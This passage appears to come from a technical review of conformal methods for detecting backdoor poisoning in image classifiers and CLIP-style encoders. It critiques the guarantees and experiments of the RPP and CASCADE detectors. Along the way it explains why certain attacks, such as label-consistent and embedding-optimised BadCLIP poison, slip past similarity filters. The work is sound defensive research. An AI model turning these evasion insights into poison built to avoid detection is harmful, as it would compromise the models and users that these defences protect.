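The false-positive rates are harder to reconcile with the theory. Of the 50 combinations of attack and imbalance ratio, 38 have rates above 6 percent, and 14 of those have rates above 15 percent. An unlucky reference set could explain some of these, but a set of 100 images gives a rate above 15 percent only about once in 640 draws. Lin and colleagues also averaged their results over several runs, which should have removed much of the effect of luck.

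The excess also appears on datasets other than CIFAR-10. In a separate series of BadNets experiments at the same α, false-positive rates reached 23.9 percent on SVHN, 24.6 percent on ImageNet10 and 31.2 percent on TinyImageNet. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally unbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, they ranged from 10.9 to 24.3 percent over six attacks, all well above the bound.

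### Trained-on images and held-out references

One possible cause is that the two sets are used differently in training. The preliminary model that scores the clean suspect images was also trained on them, but the published algorithm keeps the reference images out of that training. The proof assumes that the images are independent draws from one distribution and concludes that their shifts are exchangeable. But if a clean suspect image and a reference image swapped places, the model would train on different data and could give every image a different shift. The procedure therefore violates the requirement that reference and test examples play the same role in training.

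If the model has memorised its training images, RPP's false-positive rate can rise or fall, depending on the noise. It rises when the training images look more stable than the reference images, because RPP then flags too many of them. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on a memorised image and 0.80 on a similar reference image. Weak noise might lower these to 0.97 and 0.70, for shifts of 0.02 and 0.10, so the memorised image looks more stable. Strong noise might lower both to 0.10, for shifts of 0.89 and 0.70. The memorised image then looks less stable than the reference image, because its probability started higher.

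The thresholds suggest where each case applies. On balanced data, a typical clean image shifts by more than 0.5, so the noise is strong and memorisation may do little harm, or even lower the false-positive rate. At ratio 200, the threshold is about 0.001, and most images belong to a class that the model predicts very confidently even under noise. Small differences in confidence between memorised and unseen images could then determine which images RPP flags. If only 7.5 percent of the clean suspect images were so well memorised that they shifted less than any reference image, the false-positive rate would rise from 5.9 to 13 percent.

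Lin and colleagues do not compare clean images that the preliminary model trained on with clean images that it did not. In their closest experiment, which uses 1,000 set-aside images, the reference and test images came from the same pool and so had the same training history. For BadNets on balanced data, the false positive rate is 5.9 percent with the ordinary procedure and 4.0 percent with the set-aside images, a small gap for 100 reference images. At ratio 200, the rates are 14.3 and 5.1 percent. The experiment therefore confirms that the ranking argument works when exchangeability holds, but it does not test the difference in training history that could make the argument fail in use.

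Class proportions might also explain part of the gap at high ratios, since both halves of the pool have the same class mix, but they are not the main cause. When Lin and colleagues used reference images drawn with the same class proportions as the training set, the average false-positive rate over the ten attacks was 12.6 percent at ratio 100 and 12.4 percent at ratio 200, against 13.2 and 13.0 percent in the table. They also propose storing a small balanced reference set and re-sampling it to match the proportions in the suspect data, which could itself raise the false-positive rate. At ratio 200, about 96 of 100 reference images would have to come from the largest class. If the stored set held only ten images of that class, each would appear nine or ten times, and the sixth smallest shift would usually be that of the most stable one. A clean image from the largest class would be more stable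 than all ten with probability 1/11, so the false-positive rate would be about 9 percent instead of 5.9.

Other results count against memorisation as the whole explanation. Longer training should worsen memorisation, but when Lin and colleagues trained preliminary models for 20, 50 and 100 passes through the data, the false-positive rate on balanced CIFAR-10 with BadNets fell from 9.8 to 6.3 and then to 4.5 percent. At ratio 200 it rose from 14.4 to 15.4 percent and stayed there. The rate also varies with the attack more than memorisation alone would predict. On balanced data it is 3.2 percent for SIG and 19.6 percent for Narcissus, although the clean images and the training procedure are much the same. At ratio 200, moving the BadNets target from the largest class to one of the small ones gives a rate of 6.0 percent.

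So the difference in training history invalidates the proof, but we don't know how many of the excess false positives it causes. The defender could measure this directly with little effort by taking 2,000 trusted clean images, adding a random half of them to the preliminary model's training data, and comparing how often RPP flags each half.

A larger reference set would not solve the problem. It reduces the variation between reference sets, and on MNIST the false-positive rate generally fell as Lin and colleagues enlarged the set from 100 to 1,000 images. But if trained-on and held-out images have different distributions of shifts, a larger set only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

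### Two ways to equalise the training history

The simpler repair is to add the reference images to the preliminary model's training data. Adding 100 images to 50,000 takes almost no extra computation. The training procedure must treat the reference images exactly like the suspect images, with the same augmentation, the same number of passes and no marker of where they came from. Clean suspect images and reference images then play the same role in training, and if they also come from the same population, their shifts are exchangeable. This repair restores the bound on average over reference sets, and AdaDetect's mixed pool relies on the same principle.

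If careful reviewers labelled the reference images while the suspect labels came from the web, the model may fit the two groups differently even though it trains on both. Training on the reference images may also reduce the test's power. Where memorisation makes clean images more stable, it will now do the same for the reference images, which lowers the threshold and lets more poison through.

The alternative is cross-fitting. The defender randomly divides the suspect dataset into, say, five parts and trains five preliminary models, each on a different four. Each model scores the part it did not train on and the whole reference set, and the defender ranks each suspect image against the reference shifts from the same model. That model was not trained on the suspect image or the reference images, so this is an ordinary split test with the usual guarantee for each image.

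Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a related procedure, cross-conformal calibration, which divides the known normal examples into parts and uses them both to fit the detector and to calibrate it. This saves data when normal examples are scarce, but it gives a weaker guarantee, which they note is not equivalent to that of a split test. The five-part scheme above avoids weakening the guarantee in this way because it divides only the suspect data and never trains on the reference set.

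Cross-fitting takes more computing time. Lin and colleagues report that training one preliminary model takes 9.64 minutes on balanced CIFAR-10 and 3.65 hours on TinyImageNet. Training five models, each on four fifths of the data, would take roughly 39 minutes and 15 hours. Each model would also train on only about four fifths of the poisoned images. RPP depends on the preliminary model having learned the backdoor, so if an attack barely succeeds with all its poisoned images, some of the five models might not learn the backdoor well enough for RPP to detect it. Training on both sets avoids this problem and is probably the better first choice for RPP.

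### Earlier tests of inputs and whole models

Two conformal detectors from 2023 also use clean references, but do not examine training data. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests the inputs that a trained model receives. The defender cannot see the training data but has 1,000 clean validation examples. The inputs arrive after training, so the trained-on versus held-out problem doesn't arise as long as the validation examples were not in the training set either.

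Their theorem is also a correct version of the kind of statement that Lin and colleagues attempted. It holds for the particular reference set a defender has, except with a small probability δ that the defender chooses. The price is a stricter threshold. Instead of the point below which a share 1 − α of the reference scores fall, Xian and colleagues use the point for the share

$$1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

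With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.043. A defender who wants at most 5 percent false positives must therefore flag only inputs that score above about 99.3 percent of the reference examples. With 100 reference examples, the added term would be 0.136, so the theorem could not support a 5 percent limit.

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) tests whole models. The defender has a small set of clean data and a model that may contain a backdoor, but not the model's training set. The defender trains a few comparison models, called shadow models, on the clean data, using the same architecture as the inspected model. Each model's score measures how strongly its predictions on noisy images concentrate on a single class, since a backdoor tends to pull predictions towards its target class. The shadow models' scores form the reference set.

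Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are not exchangeable with those of a clean model under inspection, which has usually been trained on far more data. They instead assume that shadow models tend to score higher than clean inspected models (stochastic dominance). A clean model is then less likely to exceed the threshold than it would be under exchangeability, which makes the test more cautious. The assumption seems to have left some room for error in their experiments. To gain power, they optionally discard up to a fifth of the reference scores, starting with the largest. With 100 shadow models, discarding 20 scores would raise the average false-positive rate in their bound from 5.9 to about 25 percent, but the rates they observed on four image sets were between 0 and 10 percent.

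The same approach would work for RPP only if clean images used to train the preliminary model reliably shifted *more* under noise than held-out clean images. They may do so under strong noise, but at high imbalance they could easily shift less.

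## Testing against suspected poison: the CASCADE method

RPP needs images that the defender knows to be clean, but CASCADE, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, needs no trusted data. The defender builds the reference set from the pairs in the suspect dataset that look most like poison, then tests the hypothesis that each doubtful pair is poisoned too. The scores come from ready-made encoders, not from a model trained on the suspect data. If one of those encoders happened to be trained on part of the dataset, that affects reference and test pairs alike, so CASCADE avoids the mismatch in training history that undermines RPP's bound.

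### Overlapping similarity scores

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) proposes a version of the cosine-similarity filter in which the defender labels a random sample by hand to choose the threshold. On Flickr-PASCAL, a small collection of captioned photographs, clean pairs centred on a distance (one minus the similarity) of 0.75 and poisoned pairs on 0.85. A threshold of 0.80 removed enough poison to defeat the attack. Chen and colleagues call this filter CLIPScore and use it as a baseline.

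It works less well on the much larger Conceptual Captions, or CC3M. For seven of the nine attacks that Chen and colleagues tried, a typical poisoned pair still looks worse than 99 percent of the clean pairs. But to catch every poisoned pair, the defender would have to discard 29 to 65 percent of the clean ones, depending on the attack. Some altered captions fit their images fairly well (a deer looks more like a cat than a lorry does), so these pairs are hard to tell apart from clean pairs with loose captions.

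Other attacks leave hardly any mismatch between image and caption. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the CLIPScore filter against 19 attacks, with the filter set to discard about 5 percent of the clean data. It removed 97.4 percent of the poison from a simple patch attack, 9.1 percent from a text-guided attack, 1.1 percent from C² Attack, and none from two attacks on models that generate text about images. They did not test CASCADE, but their results are relevant to it because its first stage also checks for this mismatch.

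### Stage I: the consistency gap

Chen and colleagues compare the given caption with a description derived from the image. The description comes from a captioning system by Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021), in *ClipCap*, where a small network converts a CLIP image embedding into input for the language model GPT-2, which then writes a caption. CASCADE uses the small network as a fixed map G from image embeddings to text embeddings. For an image embedding x and a caption embedding t, the consistency gap is

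$$\Delta = \left|\,\kappa(x, G(x)) - \kappa(x, t)\,\right|,$$

where κ is cosine similarity.

Suppose the picture of the deer has a similarity of 0.30 with its generated description and 0.12 with the caption "An image of cat", for a gap of 0.18. A clean cartoon might have similarities of 0.19 with its generated description and 0.16 with its real caption, for a gap of 0.03. CLIPScore uses only the caption similarities, 0.12 and 0.16, so it barely distinguishes the two pairs. The gap separates them because it allows for the cartoon's poor match with any text. Because the gap is an absolute value, a clean caption that fits much better than the generated description also gets a large gap.

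Chen and colleagues do not explain how the output of ClipCap's network becomes a single vector comparable with a CLIP embedding. The network produces a sequence of vectors, each the size of a GPT-2 word embedding, and Mokady and colleagues describe the spaces of CLIP and GPT-2 as independent. A defender could let GPT-2 write the caption and pass it through CLIP's text encoder, but that is a guess. The choice may not matter much. Chen and colleagues tried five captioning networks on four attacks, and in every case the attack success rate after filtering was zero and the accuracy was between 58.2 and 60.0 percent. However, they expect that a dataset with captions in several languages may need its own map.

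CASCADE next fits a mixture of three normal distributions to the gaps of all the pairs in the dataset. Clean pairs should dominate the component with the lowest mean. For a pair with gap z, the responsibility of that component is the probability, under the fitted mixture, that z came from it:

$$r(z) = \frac{\phi_1\,\mathcal N(z\mid\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\phi_l\,\mathcal N(z\mid\mu_l,\sigma_l^2)}.$$

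The weights φ are the shares of the three components, 𝒩 is the normal density, and component 1 has the lowest mean. CASCADE admits a pair as clean if its responsibility r(z) is above 0.8. As an example, the components could have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, means of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20, and standard deviations of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. A gap of 0.03 would have a responsibility of 0.98, so CASCADE would admit the pair. A gap of 0.08 would have a responsibility of 0.33, so the pair would go on to Stage II.

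The 100 pairs with the largest gaps become the reference set. CASCADE treats them as poisoned without testing them. For eight attacks, Chen and colleagues report how many of these pairs were actually poisoned, and the share ranged from 92 to 98 percent.

*Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes SafeCLIP, an earlier training method that also sorts data with a mixture model. SafeCLIP fits the mixture to the image-caption similarities themselves and puts a pair in its "safe" set if the pair belongs to the high-similarity component with probability above 0.9. In the best case, this cut the share of poison from 0.05 percent in the whole dataset to 0.000375 percent in the safe set. SafeCLIP has no equivalent of CASCADE's second stage.

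Chen and colleagues chose the three settings (three components, a threshold of 0.8, 100 reference pairs) using experiments in which they knew which pairs were poisoned. With only one component, every pair has a responsibility of 1, so Stage I would admit almost the whole dataset, and detection was poor. A threshold much above 0.8 left almost nothing in the clean set. CASCADE found all the poison with reference sets of 50 to 400 pairs, but larger sets took in too many clean pairs. A defender who doesn't know which pairs are poisoned cannot tune the method this way and would have to hope that the same settings suit another dataset.

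### Stage II: ranking the captions

Stage II ignores the images. It relies on the fact that the attacker's captions all name the same object, so their embeddings lie close together. Let S be a set of reference captions. The score of a caption with embedding t is

$$A(t;S) = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t'\in S}\kappa(t,t').$$

A low score means that the caption resembles the suspected poison. CASCADE tests the null hypothesis H₀, that the pair is poisoned, against the alternative that it is clean. It clears the pair if the conformal p-value is at or below a chosen level ε, and otherwise flags it. It therefore flags a pair when the evidence is inconclusive.

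Suppose the 100 reference captions are variations on "An image of cat", with scores between 0.10 and 0.25. At ε = 0.05, CASCADE clears a pair only if at most four reference captions score at least as high as the pair's caption. A caption about a beach might score 0.55. No reference caption scores that high, so p = 1/101 and CASCADE clears the pair. A poisoned caption might score 0.15, with 60 reference captions at or above it. Its p-value is 61/101, so the pair stays flagged.

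The average similarity to 100 captions equals the dot product of the test caption's normalised embedding with the mean of the 100 normalised reference embeddings. Stage II therefore measures how close each caption is to one average caption. An ordinary caption for a photograph of a cat is also close to that average. If Stage I has not already admitted the pair, Stage II will probably flag it, because the score does not depend on whether the photograph shows a cat. Stage II's false positives should therefore fall mainly in the attacker's target class, leaving fewer clean examples of that class for training.

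### What Theorem 1 bounds

The guarantee rests on Assumption 1 in the paper, under which the test pair and the reference pairs are independent draws from one poisoned distribution and have exchangeable scores. Theorem 1 then gives the usual conformal bound for a poisoned pair:

$$\Pr(p \le \epsilon \mid H_0) \le \epsilon.$$

With leave-one-out scoring, exchangeable pairs don't give exactly exchangeable scores, though the discrepancy is usually small. A more serious doubt is whether the 100 most mismatched pairs are exchangeable with the rest of the poison. If the exchangeability assumption holds, the theorem limits the chance that CASCADE clears a poisoned pair *that has reached Stage II*.

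The bound is an average over reference sets, so with ε = 0.05 an unlucky set can let more than 5 percent of poisoned pairs pass as clean, as with RPP. Chen and colleagues read the bound more broadly, saying that at most 5 percent can pass "even in the worst case".

The broader reading also leaves out the poison that Stage I admits as clean. In the published algorithm, no later step tests those pairs again. Let M be the number of poisoned pairs in the dataset, M_b the number that Stage I admits, and M_r the number in the reference set. Treating these counts as given, and applying the theorem to everything that reaches Stage II, we get

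$$\text{expected number missed} \;\le\; M_b + \epsilon\,(M - M_b - M_r).$$

Suppose an attack contains M = 15,000 poisoned pairs. If Stage I admits M_b = 300 of them and the reference set holds another 96, testing the remaining 14,604 at a level of 0.05 allows about 730 more misses. The total is 1,030 misses, or 6.9 percent of the poison. The theorem puts no limit on M_b, which could be most of M if every caption in the attack fits its image.

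The theorem also does not limit how many clean pairs CASCADE flags. It would hold even if Stage II never cleared anything. Only experiments can measure the false-positive rate and the share of clean pairs among the flagged ones.

A filter can keep its miss rate within a valid bound and still miss enough poison for the attack to work. Li and colleagues give an example from their own filter, TraceGuard, which is not conformal. It found 91.3 percent of the poison in a backdoor attack called ToxicTextCLIP. In a control experiment, they removed only the poisoned pairs that the filter had found and trained on the rest. With 8.7 percent of the poison left, the attack still succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent when they removed all of it.

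### Detection on CC3M

Chen and colleagues poisoned 0.5 percent of CC3M with each of nine attacks in turn, mostly with "banana" as the target class. They cite earlier work for this rate, including *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023), but Bansal and colleagues altered 1,500 of 3 million pairs, or 0.05 percent. Chen and colleagues' main results therefore use a rate ten times as high, and the lowest rate they report is 0.3 percent. Carlini and Terzis's attack worked at 0.01 percent. At that rate, 3 million pairs would contain only 300 poisoned ones, and a reference set of 100 examples, all poisoned, would use a third of them.

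Two numbers measure how well the detectors work. The false-positive rate at full detection is the share of clean pairs that a detector flags when its cut-off is just loose enough to catch every poisoned pair, so it depends on the single best-hidden poisoned pair. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes performance on the typical pair. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

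The strongest competitor on the false-positive measure is dimensionality-aware outlier detection, or DAO. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, apply it to the embeddings of a CLIP model that they have trained on the suspect data. They found that poisoned images lie in unusually empty regions. In a random batch of 2,048 pairs there are few other poisoned images, so the nearest neighbours of a poisoned image are mostly clean and far away. Let d(z) be the distance from a point z to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 16. The DAO score of an image q is

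$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o}\left(\frac{d(q)}{d(o)}\right)^{m(o)},$$

where o runs over the k nearest neighbours of q, and m(o) is an estimate of the number of dimensions in which the data spread out near o. If d(q) is 0.9, while every neighbour has d(o) = 0.6 and m(o) = 4, the score is 1.5 to the fourth power, or about 5. A score near 1 means that the image is about as isolated as its neighbours.

The table gives the averages over the nine attacks and the two attacks on which CASCADE does worst.

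| Detector | False positives at full detection, average | LC | BadCLIP | AUROC, average | LC | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | 5.79% | 11.51% | 15.44% | 0.9867 | 0.9453 | 0.9358 |
| DAO | 7.85% | 18.94% | 8.68% | 0.9294 | 0.8274 | 0.9424 |
| CLIPScore | 45.84% | 40.26% | 64.77% | 0.9614 | 0.7864 | 0.9010 |

On the other seven attacks, CASCADE has an AUROC of 0.9999 and flags between 3.2 and 4.1 percent of clean pairs when set to catch every poisoned pair. So about one clean pair in 10,000 looks more suspicious than a typical poisoned pair, but three or four in 100 look more suspicious than the best-hidden one. CLIPScore has a more extreme version of this pattern, which is why it has a higher average AUROC than DAO but far more false positives. Because poison is rare, even 5.79 percent of the clean pairs is many times the number of poisoned ones.

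In the label-consistent (LC) attack, as Bansal and colleagues describe it, the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose real captions already mention the target, and leaves those captions unchanged. A picture of bananas with a small patch in the corner still matches its caption, so its gap should not be large, and Stage II cannot distinguish its caption from those of untouched banana pictures. BadCLIP is hard to detect because the attacker optimises the trigger in the embedding space itself, which probably brings the altered image closer to its false caption. Results for BadCLIP also depend on the implementation. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, CLIPScore caught 97.7 percent of the poison from an attack of that name but also flagged 3.6 percent of the clean data. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.94, compared with 0.90 in the table.

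CASCADE's lead of two percentage points over DAO is not strong evidence that it ranks pairs better, especially as DAO does better on two of the nine attacks. With the same type of image encoder, Huang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.9996 for DAO, while Chen and colleagues report 0.83 to 0.97. The poisoning rates differ, and the embeddings may come from differently trained models, so both sets of results could be right. But for two attacks, Chen and colleagues' DAO figures are inconsistent with each other. For BadNets, they report that DAO catches every poisoned pair while flagging 2.06 percent of the clean ones. Every poisoned pair must then rank as more suspicious than at least 97.94 percent of clean pairs, so the AUROC must be at least 0.979, but they report 0.953. For the Blended attack, the AUROC should be at least 0.967, but they report 0.845. CASCADE's own figures pass this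 check.

CASCADE's practical advantage is clearer. It adds about 12 minutes to ordinary training. DAO takes about 15 minutes, but it first needs a model trained on the poisoned data, and training that model took Huang and colleagues roughly 100 GPU hours per attack.

Chen and colleagues also report an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.992 on three other datasets, and between 0.968 and 0.981 with a tenth of CC3M poisoned. BadCLIP is easier to detect at higher poisoning rates, with an AUROC of 0.993 at 2 percent, but Chen and colleagues don't explain why. When attackers design the poison to evade both stages, the AUROC falls to between 0.94 and 0.96.

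None of these results tests Theorem 1, because both measures depend only on how a detector ranks the pairs, and converting a score into a p-value cannot improve the ranking. A defender without labels also cannot find the cut-off for full detection. Chen and colleagues mention ε = 0.05 as an illustration but do not give the level they used. At an unstated cut-off, CASCADE found 98.2 to 100 percent of the poison from five attacks, which would be compatible with a 5 percent limit on misses. To test the theorem, they could use the labels they already have to count the poisoned pairs that Stage II clears at several values of ε.

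### Training on the filtered data

Chen and colleagues tested whether filtering protects a model by training CLIP on the pairs that CASCADE had passed as clean. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary ImageNet pictures that the trained model classifies correctly. The model classifies a picture by choosing the class name whose caption lies closest to it. The attack success rate is the share of pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class when the trigger is added. All figures are averages over the nine attacks.

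| Training data or defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 59.69% | not applicable |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 58.90% | 80.37% |
| DAO | 56.07% | 3.71% |
| InverTune | 55.92% | 0.46% |
| CASCADE, Stage I only | 30.15% | 14.00% |
| CASCADE | 58.17% | 0.12% |

InverTune doesn't filter the data. It reconstructs the trigger from the poisoned model and then adjusts the model to ignore it.

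CASCADE nearly eliminates the backdoors and lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Filtering would probably lower accuracy more in a model trained from scratch. Huang and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on CC3M and reached only 17 to 19 percent on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues report accuracy near 60 percent after ten passes through the data at a very low learning rate, which suggests that they started from an existing CLIP model trained mostly on other data. On six other image collections, the model trained after CASCADE averages 66.1 percent, compared with 72.0 percent for the original CLIP. Chen and colleagues don't give the average for a model trained on clean data, so we can't tell how much of that loss is due to the filter.

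The Stage I row gives the results of training only on the pairs that Stage I admits. Accuracy is halved because too few pairs remain, and Stage II recovers the rest of the clean data. The average attack success rate is 14 percent, but the rate is 36.7 percent for LC, 89.3 percent for BadCLIP and zero for the other seven attacks. Stage I probably admitted poisoned pairs from both LC and BadCLIP, and Theorem 1 does not cover poison admitted at that stage.

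That makes the final row hard to explain. In the published algorithm, Stage II only adds pairs to those admitted by Stage I. The full method should therefore train on the same poisoned pairs as before, yet attack success falls to 0.8 percent for LC and 0.3 percent for BadCLIP. The extra clean pairs may dilute the poison until it no longer works. For BadCLIP, the optimised trigger might also fool a model weakened by training on so little data, even if the admitted set contains no poison. Or Stage II may have retested the admitted pairs in the experiments, contrary to the published algorithm. Counting the poisoned pairs that Stage I admits in these two attacks would help decide between these explanations and supply the missing M_b in the bound on misses.

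## Is a reference set of suspected poison exchangeable with the remaining poison?

Assumption 1 treats CASCADE's 100 reference pairs and the remaining poison as independent draws from one distribution, but the reference pairs are the ones with the largest consistency gaps in the dataset. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, about 16,500 of CC3M's roughly 3.3 million pairs are poisoned, so the reference set contains roughly the most mismatched 0.6 percent of them. The bound requires these pairs to be representative of the remaining poison, at least in their captions.

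### The case for Assumption 1

Chen and colleagues call the assumption idealised and concede that taking the top 100 does not strictly give independent draws from the poisoned distribution. They argue that the set should come close to the ideal because nearly all the reference pairs are poisoned, and that CASCADE works well even when the set is much worse.

For the first point, they report the purity of the reference set under eight attacks. With 100 reference pairs, purity ranges from 92.0 percent for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, to 98.0 percent for Trojan. Blended is at 95.0 percent, and the other five attacks are between 96.5 and 97.2 percent. With 50 pairs, purity is 100 percent for six of the eight attacks. With 400 pairs, it falls to between 80.7 and 91.5 percent.

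For the second point, they mixed clean pairs into the reference set and measured the AUROC again. The table gives the AUROC range over seven attacks and lists BadCLIP separately.

| Share of reference pairs that are clean | 50 pairs, seven attacks | 50 pairs, BadCLIP | 400 pairs, seven attacks | 400 pairs, BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9999 | 0.9358 | 0.9999 | 0.9358 |
| 40% | 0.9981–0.9999 | 0.9127 | 0.9884–0.9995 | 0.9248 |
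| 60% | 0.9845–0.9901 | 0.8927 | 0.9802–0.9993 | 0.9271 |
| 80% | 0.9069–0.9217 | 0.8752 | 0.9842–0.9911 | 0.9191 |

These are good results for a detector whose reference set is four fifths wrong, and they make it unlikely that a few clean pairs in CASCADE's reference set would ruin its ranking. But neither result is direct evidence about Assumption 1.

The purity figures also leave out the label-consistent attack, where purity is most in doubt. Its captions still match their pictures, so few of the poisoned pairs should have large gaps. If the reference captions rarely mention bananas, it is unclear how Stage II singles out banana captions, yet CASCADE's AUROC is 0.945. The size of the attack is also unclear. A rate of 0.5 percent would require about 16,500 pictures whose own captions mention bananas, but the CASCADE paper reports an undefended success rate of 83.58 percent, exactly what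 Bansal and colleagues obtained with 1,500 pairs. The attack may have used fewer pairs than the stated rate implies, or the success rate may come from the earlier paper.

### A pure reference set can be unrepresentative

Suppose every reference pair is poisoned, so purity is 100 percent. Suppose also that the scores of poisoned captions in general are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the reference set contains only the most mismatched pairs, whose captions' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. With 100 reference pairs and ε = 0.05, CASCADE clears a caption if at most four reference captions score at least as high. The fifth-highest reference score is about 0.475 on average. Poisoned captions that score above it are cleared, so the miss rate is about 52 percent, ten times the intended limit.

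Even if the poisoned captions were much more alike, the miss rate would not fall, because a p-value depends only on the order of the scores. If poisoned captions scored between 0.10 and 0.12 and the reference captions between 0.10 and 0.11, the miss rate would still be 52 percent. With scores that close together, a defender could clear only captions that score well above the whole reference set, say by 0.1. That would probably work against most of the attacks tested, but the defender would have to set the margin by hand, and conformal tests are supposed to replace such thresholds.

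The same problem is familiar from learning with positive and unlabelled data, where some examples are known to be positive and the status of the rest is unknown. In medical records, for instance, a diagnosis shows that a patient has a disease, but the absence of one does not show that the patient is healthy. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, write e(x) for the probability that a positive example x gets a label, and c for the average of this probability over all positives. The labelled examples then have the density

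$$f_{\text{labelled}}(x) = \frac{e(x)}{c}\, f_{\text{positive}}(x).$$

Every labelled example is positive by definition, so purity is perfect, but the two densities agree only if e(x) is constant, and often it isn't. People with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor, and *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) mentions labelled examples that people chose because they were more obviously positive. CASCADE is designed to select the more obvious positives too. It adds a poisoned pair to the reference set only if the pair's gap is among the largest in the dataset, which excludes the poisoned pairs that most resemble clean data.

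CASCADE's bound could still hold, no matter how extreme the reference pictures are, because Stage II looks only at captions. If the attacker assigns captions to pictures at random, and the picture alone determines the size of the gap, then every poisoned caption is equally likely to enter the reference set. The reference captions would then be a random sample of the poisoned ones, and the bound would hold apart from the small leave-one-out asymmetry.

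But the gap includes the similarity between the picture and the given caption, so the wording has some influence, and taking only the extreme top of the distribution magnifies that influence. Suppose one template supplies 10 percent of the poisoned captions, and gaps are normally distributed with the same spread for every template. If this template's average gap is half a standard deviation above the average for the rest, it makes up about 30 percent of the top 0.6 percent, and if the difference is a full standard deviation, about 61 percent.

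Captions from that template will then tend to have low scores, because the reference set contains many captions like them. If they all score below the other poisoned captions, and 39 of the 100 reference captions come from the other templates, a caption from one of those templates is cleared if it ranks in the top five of 40, which has probability 12.5 percent. These captions make up nine tenths of the poison, so the overall miss rate is about 11 percent. With the smaller difference, it is about 6 percent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a realistic bias could leave the miss rate anywhere from slightly above ε to a few times ε, and the theorem does not determine where in that range it falls.

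The bias can also lower the miss rate. In the first example, if the most mismatched pairs had the oddest captions, with scores between 0.5 and 1, the miss rate would be about 2.5 percent instead of 5. At ε = 0.05, bias can lower the miss rate by at most five percentage points but can raise it by up to 95.

Making a reference set purer can make the test's error rate worse, as an experiment under the clean null shows. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) started with reference sets of ordinary images that contained 1, 3 or 5 percent outliers. Their Naive-Trim method removes that same percentage of the set, starting with the highest scores. This takes out many of the outliers, but also some ordinary images that score high. The rates of wrongly flagged ordinary images below are averages over six image datasets, with a target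 of 1 percent.

| Outliers in the reference set | Left in place | After Naive-Trim |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% |

The contaminated reference sets stayed within the target, but the trimmed ones exceeded it because the images left after trimming were no longer a fair sample of ordinary images. This effect may be weaker in CASCADE, which selects on the gap rather than directly on the score it later ranks.

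Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that examples remain exchangeable after selection if the selection rule ignores their order and the selected examples are compared only with each other. The p-value of a selected test example is then still valid. For CASCADE, this result would cover a procedure that took the 200 pairs with the largest gaps, put a random half in the reference set and tested the other half. It does not cover a test of the pairs outside the top 100, which are the only pairs that CASCADE's second stage tests. A guarantee limited to the most blatant poison would also be of little use, since Stage I already finds that poison.

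### Clean pairs in the reference set

Impurity, which Chen and colleagues measured, mainly affects the other kind of error. Suppose that clean captions always score above poisoned ones, and that the clean captions under test rank evenly among the few clean captions in the reference set. There are again 100 reference pairs, and ε = 0.05.

With four or fewer clean pairs in the reference set, every clean test pair is still cleared, because at most four reference captions can score as high as its caption. With eight clean pairs, as under WaNet, a clean test caption is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to ninth against them, and CASCADE clears it only if it ranks in the top five. CASCADE therefore clears 5/9 (56 percent) of the clean pairs that reach Stage II and wrongly flags the rest. The table applies the same calculation to three of the attacks, using the reported purities.

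| Attack | 50 reference pairs | 100 reference pairs | 400 reference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 100% cleared | 100% cleared | 54% cleared |
| Blended | 100% cleared | 83% cleared | 28% cleared |
| WaNet | 40% cleared | 56% cleared | 26% cleared |

Eight clean captions in the reference set score above all the poisoned pairs, so a poisoned pair's p-value cannot fall below 9/101. At ε = 0.05, CASCADE therefore misses none of the poisoned pairs that reach Stage II. Bashari and colleagues prove a more general result for the clean null, where contamination makes the test more conservative as long as the contaminants tend to score higher than the clean examples. With clean and poisoned examples swapped, their bound gives a miss rate of at most 1.1 percent when eight clean captions outscore all the poison.

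Even in the worst case, where the clean reference captions all score low, impurity adds few misses by itself. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that if a share η of the reference points may come from anywhere, the error bound grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − η). At 92 percent purity, the bound would therefore be 5.4 percent instead of 5. Chen and colleagues' appeal to purity would then be sound if the poisoned 92 percent were a random sample of the poison. The theory of contaminated reference data generally assumes this. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024), for example, treats all the reference points as independent draws from a mixture of good and bad data, which makes the good ones representative, but taking the top 100 does not ensure that the poisoned captions among them are representative.

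Impurity can even hide the effect of an unrepresentative sample. In the first example, poisoned captions score up to 1, but those in the reference set score only up to 0.5. Adding two clean captions that score above 1 to the reference set lowers its purity to 98 percent and leaves the miss rate at about 51 percent. Adding eight lowers the purity to 92 percent and the miss rate to zero, because the clean captions alone push every poisoned caption's p-value above 0.05. A low observed miss rate therefore doesn't show that the reference set is representative. Under WaNet and Blended, clean captions in the reference set could be the main reason the miss rate is low.

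### An experiment on the miss rate

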